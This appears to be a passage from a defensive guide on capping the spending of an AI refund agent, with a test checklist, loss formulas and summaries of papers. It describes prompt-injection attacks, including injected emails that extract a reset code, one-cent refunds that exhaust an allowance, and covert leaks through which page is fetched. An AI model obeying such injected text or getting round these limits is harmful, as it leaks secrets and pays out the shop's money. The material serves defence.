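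A race may not appear in every run, so the shop should repeat the parallel test many times. When it removes the lock to check that the test catches the race, it should also add a short pause between reading the total and updating it, which makes the failure much more likely. It should also repeat the crash test at each point between the reservation and settlement.

| Situation | Test | Expected outcome | Deletion that should make the test fail |
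|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dollar limit | Refund 50 orders at $100, then one order at $0.01 | The first call pays $5,000; the second is refused | The comparison with $5,000 |
| Exact order limit | Refund 200 orders at $1, then one more at $1 | The first call pays $200; the second is refused | The comparison with 200 orders |
| Hostile amounts | Send -20, 0, NaN, 2⁶² cents, and a call that includes `amount_each` twice | Every call is refused and the total doesn't change | The check for that value |
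| Hostile filter | Use a filter that matches 8,000 orders and declare a count of 10 | The call is refused and nobody is paid | The count by trusted code |
| New sessions | Open 40 sessions in turn, each requesting two $100 refunds | The first 25 sessions are paid $5,000 in total; the other 15 are refused | The team as the counter key |
| Parallel calls | Send 20 calls at once, each for 10 different orders at $100 | Exactly five calls pay, for a total of $5,000 | The lock on the team's total |
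| Crash | Stop the enforcement point after it has paid 180 orders at $20 but before it settles; restart it and request 180 others at $20 | The recorded total is at least $3,600 and the new call is refused | The reservation before payment |
| Retry | Block the reply to a refund and resend the call; then reuse its identifier for different orders | Each customer is paid once, with one charge recorded; the reuse is refused | The comparison with the saved order list |
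| Counter store unavailable | Stop the store and request a $1 refund | The call is refused and no payment request leaves the shop | The refusal when the total is missing |

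## Setting the number and judging the harm it still allows

The refund agent could pass every test in that checklist and still pay $5,000 a day to the wrong people, because a limit restricts how much the agent does but not which actions it takes. Before choosing a limit, the shop has to work out what an attacker could do within it.

### One permitted message, two outcomes

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes two small agents that a monitor limits to one message per run. Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the results for both.

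In the first example, Budget Race, the agent may send only one message. It loads its user's calendar and a private reset code, then reads an email, planning to reply with the calendar if the email is a meeting request. The attacker sends a meeting request that also asks for the reset code, and the model sends the code before the plan reaches its own reply. The agent has stayed within its limit, but the attacker has the code and the monitor refuses the legitimate reply because it would be a second message.

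In the second example, Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email. The monitor then refuses every injected message, regardless of what it contains or when the model obeys the injection. The proof covers only injected calls to the sending tool, so an injected request to the inbox could still leak a secret, for instance, if the attacker can see those requests.

Dongol separates the two cases by comparing each agent with a reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. An agent leaks a pair of secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, if the attacker can send the same emails in two runs, one with each secret, and see different messages come back. The agent is "relatively secure" if, for every such pair,

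the agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) → the reference leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The reference must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send it different emails.

Suppose the reset code is 1111 in one run and 2222 in the other. The Budget Race agent sends the code, so the attacker can tell the runs apart. The reference sends only the calendar, so no email can make it reveal the code. The agent therefore fails the test. In Budget First, the agent and its reference both send only the calendar, so the agent passes.

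This definition does not cover the reply that the monitor blocked. A monitor that refused every message would also meet it, so a builder has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

Dongol advises builders to spend budgets before untrusted content arrives, which works only for tasks that don't depend on that content. The Budget First agent, for example, sends the calendar without knowing whether anyone has asked for a meeting. Before the agent opens any customer email, the shop could refund parcels that warehouse staff have logged as returned, but refunds that customers request by email have to come later.

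The proofs cover leaks by agents whose plan is fixed in advance, so they don't apply directly to fraudulent refunds or to an agent whose model chooses each call. But the reason for the order still holds, because an attacker can't use an allowance that legitimate work has already used up.

### The worst case for the refund agent

Suppose an attacker gains control of one team's agent at 21:00 on Friday, and staff discover this and stop the refunds at 9:00 on Monday, 60 hours later. The attacker can take $5,000 immediately, another $5,000 after 24 hours, when the first charges leave the window, and another $5,000 after 48 hours. This total of $15,000 is the maximum, because 60 hours divide into three periods of at most 24 hours, each with at most $5,000 in refunds.

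For a limit B, a window of length W and a time D from the first bad refund until refunds stop, the worst case is

loss ≤ B × ⌈D / W⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a total that resets at midnight, the loss could reach $20,000, because those 60 hours touch four calendar days. If the attacker controlled the agents of all six teams, the sliding window would allow $90,000, or $36,000 with the $12,000 limit for the whole account.

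Faster detection can help more than a lower limit. Halving the limit to $2,500 would reduce the worst case for one team to $7,500. Stopping the attack within 24 hours would reduce that worst case to $5,000 without refusing any genuine refunds. The $4,000 alert would help only if someone reads it on a Friday night.

The formula works for refunds because each dollar lost does the same damage. For an agent that deletes records or sends messages, the builder has to multiply the number of actions allowed by the harm of the worst one. In Budget Race, the limit is one action and the worst action gives away the reset code, so only a limit of zero would have prevented the leak.

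### Using up the allowance on purpose

An attacker who gains no money can still stop the shop from paying refunds. The easiest way is to use up the order limit. If planted text makes the agent refund 200 orders at one cent each, the shop loses only $2, but the team can't issue another refund through the agent for 24 hours. The dollar alert doesn't trigger, and the attacker can repeat this every day.

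The shop should therefore set alerts on the order count as well as the dollar total. It should also limit how many orders one conversation can refund, since a $300 limit per conversation wouldn't stop 200 one-cent refunds.

Separate allowances would protect work that doesn't involve text from outsiders. For example, the shop could divide each team's limit as follows:

| Work | Dollars per 24 hours | Orders per 24 hours | Most an injected instruction can take in 60 hours |
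|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds from lists that staff enter | $3,500 | 140 | $0 |
| Refunds in conversations that have read customer text | $1,500 | 60 | $4,500 |

An attacker could still use up the second allowance and delay refunds requested by email. But refunds for returned parcels would continue, and the worst case would fall from $15,000 to $4,500. The drawback is that genuine email requests could exhaust their $1,500 while the other $3,500 sat unused.

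The enforcement point has to choose the allowance from its own record of what the agent has read in the conversation, just as it takes the counter key from an authenticated identity. Order notes and product reviews also count as customer text. Once the agent has read any customer text, the conversation has to stay on the smaller allowance until a new session clears the model's memory. In Dongol's example of what can go wrong otherwise, an agent loses its sending tool whenever it reads an email but gets it back with each new trusted report. The old email is still in the model's context, so the model obeys it and sends the new report to the attacker.

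### A number from the tolerable loss

The worst-case formula also works in reverse. If the shop can afford to lose L in one incident, the limit should be at most

B = L / ⌈D / W⌉

If the tolerable loss is $6,000 and detection takes 60 hours, each team's limit should be $2,000 a day. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is or how well the model resists one, so it is the best basis for a hard limit when the inputs may be hostile. However, it doesn't show whether the shop can do its normal business within that limit.

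### A number from clean runs

Records of normal operation show how much an agent needs. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses such records alongside stricter rules. Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit constraints, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum amount per transfer or a total number of emails. It also assigns the task to a category with a list of permitted tools. During the task, ordinary code blocks any call that breaks one of these rules.

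Three further thresholds for each category come from the records of clean runs. They cover total tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens used. Each is set at the 95th percentile, which about 95% of clean runs didn't exceed. If a call would cross a threshold, the program holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by 50%. A threshold of 10 calls would exceed 100 after six interventions, so these thresholds slow the agent down but don't set a firm limit.

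On DTap, a set of simulated tasks in 14 fields, the system lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. In customer service, which includes refunds, the share fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. On three other benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, agents completed 80.4% of DTap tasks with the system and 80.7% without it.

Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time, on DTap's telecom tasks and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks:

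| Controls in force | Successful attacks, telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit rules for single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Explicit limits on totals added | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| List of permitted tools added | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Thresholds from clean runs added | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The rules for single calls, which include permitted recipients, made the largest difference on both. They also came first, so the later controls had fewer attacks left to stop. On AgentDyn, the thresholds lowered task completion under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

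Attacks designed to defeat the system succeeded in up to 15.7% of telecom runs. Most of these exploited altered tool descriptions, and restoring the trusted descriptions cut the success rate to 1.2%. A bigger obstacle for the shop is that the system treats the user's request as trusted, while the refund agent's requests come from customers. The agent's explicit rules would therefore have to come from staff and the order records.

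*Trident* (2026) also describes budgets based on the 95th percentile, but these limit bits of information instead of actions. The planning model never receives untrusted text. It sends a second model questions with a fixed set of answers, and each answer uses part of the budget. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice between three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A separate budget covers feedback, such as whether a call succeeded.

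The clean runs gave budgets of 39 to 88 bits for answers and 10 to 23 bits for feedback, depending on the model. The researchers ran their experiments with budgets too high to have any effect, then used the recordings to estimate the effect of these lower budgets. Task completion under attack would have fallen by 1 to 5 percentage points, and successful attacks by 0.5 to 1.4 points from a baseline of 3.4% to 4.8% when the system granted every approval request.

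If the two budgets total b bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action. Even the lowest figures, 39 and 10 bits, allow about 560 trillion. A single bit can also be enough to select a harmful action if the policy permits it. The shop would therefore still need its dollar limit.

A percentile also fixes in advance how often normal work will hit the limit. If the shop set a hard daily limit at the 95th percentile of its past daily totals, it would turn away genuine refunds on about one day in 20, so that percentile works better as an alert than as a hard limit. Combining several such limits interrupts more normal work. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the example of seven fraud detectors that each flag 10% of clean activity and together send 47% of it for review. It therefore sets one threshold on the combined score.

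### A number from a risk model

A risk model assigns each action an expected loss, so a risky refund uses more of the budget than a safe one of the same size. *Insuring Every Action* describes a system that reserves enough for each action to cover its likely loss, and includes a simulated refund agent. The five scenarios range from a routine return to a suspicious refund without a return. The simulation also counts a loss when the agent wrongly refuses a legitimate request.

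| Control | Share of the agent's authority allowed | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 75% | $287 |
| Risk budget of 100 or less | 20% | $13 |
| Risk budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
| Risk budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Risk budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Risk budget of 1,000 or more | 100% | $302 |

A budget of 400 looks best here. Raising it from 200 to 400 allows much more work for $10 more in losses, while raising it from 400 to 700 adds less work and $95 in losses. The fixed cap allowed almost twice the loss of the 700 budget for about the same authority. The designers chose the scenarios and the losses, so the shop can copy the method but would need its own numbers.

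*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the number of attempts an agent may make. Let e be the chance that an attempt causes a serious incident, h the chance that it ends the run for any reason, including an incident, and ε the highest acceptable chance of an incident per run. If ε is below e/h, the largest permissible number of attempts is

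K = ⌊ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, with e = 0.01%, h = 1% and ε = 0.1%, the agent may make 10 attempts. If ε is at least e/h, here 1%, the run will probably end for another reason first, and no cap is needed to stay within the tolerance.

The formula assumes that e and h stay the same across attempts and don't depend on the cap. That may be reasonable for accidents, but an attacker can wait for a good moment or try new text each time. The shop could use the formula to limit retries after technical faults, but it should base its limit on stolen refunds on the tolerable loss.

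### What refusals cost

Allowing more attempts never makes an incident less likely, so if the shop counts only incidents, the smallest limit will always look best. The shop also has to count the legitimate work that a limit stops.

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) tested limits of $10 per request and $100 per day in a simulated payment system for agents. Total spending fell by 27.3%, from $550 to $400. They report a 52.8% success rate for legitimate requests, but that figure is the plain average of six scenarios, including two attacks that were supposed to fail. Without spending limits, the same average was 66.7%.

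The scenario with normal requests is more informative. The agent made 20 requests at $10 each, so a daily budget of $100 covered only half of them, and the success rate fell from 100% to 50%. The refused requests account for $100 of the $150 saved, so most of the fall in spending came from blocking normal work rather than preventing harm.

The shop can estimate how often a lower limit would pass genuine refunds to staff by replaying past refunds under it. Suppose genuine refunds exceeded $3,000 on five of the last 100 days. Lowering the limit from $5,000 to $3,000 would reduce the 60-hour worst case from $15,000 to $9,000, but would pass some refunds to staff on about one day in 20. That is probably a good trade if staff can issue those refunds the same day.

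### When a recipient list or a person does more

When the harm depends on who receives the money or data, restricting recipients reduces it more than lowering the limit does. In an example from *Trident*, an agent may pay up to $5,000, but only to an account in the company's vendor records. An email claiming that a vendor's bank details have changed therefore can't redirect a payment of any size. The cap still matters because the amount comes from the invoice, which an attacker may have written.

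The shop's equivalent is to send refunds only to the payment method used for the order. An attacker who has bought nothing then can't collect any money. The shop could still lose $5,000 a day in refunds to customers who didn't ask for them, so it needs the limit as well.

Each entry on an allowlist of recipients should name a specific account that the company controls or has verified, because the lapsed domain in the Agentforce attack and the testers' GitHub account in Mandiant's test both passed as approved destinations. Even with such an allowlist, Dongol shows that an agent allowed to fetch only one web page can leak information. Planted text can tell the agent to fetch that page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise, so an attacker who sees whether the request arrives learns whether the secret is 0.

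Human approval works best for a few large or unusual actions. In the *Trident* tests, the system asked for approval only about once per attacked run. No attack on the data-dependent tasks succeeded if the reviewer rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. *Trident* estimates that a reviewer who wrongly approved one in ten of those requests would have let through at most 0.6% of attacks. That is a larger improvement than the bit budgets gave, but it depends on the reviewer reading each request.

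An approval also has to specify the exact call, as it does for the banking agent's trades. In another of Dongol's examples, the approval covers whatever message the agent sends next, so an injected message goes out first and uses up the approval.

Approval is less effective against many small refunds that each look plausible. Staff who have to review 200 a day may start approving them without reading, and a rule that covers only calls above $1,000 misses an attacker who requests $100 at a time. The shop could instead require approval for every refund once a team's total reaches $2,000, and reserve the money while a request waits. If staff then rejected every fraudulent request, the attacker could take at most $6,000 in 60 hours, while genuine refunds could continue up to $5,000 a day.
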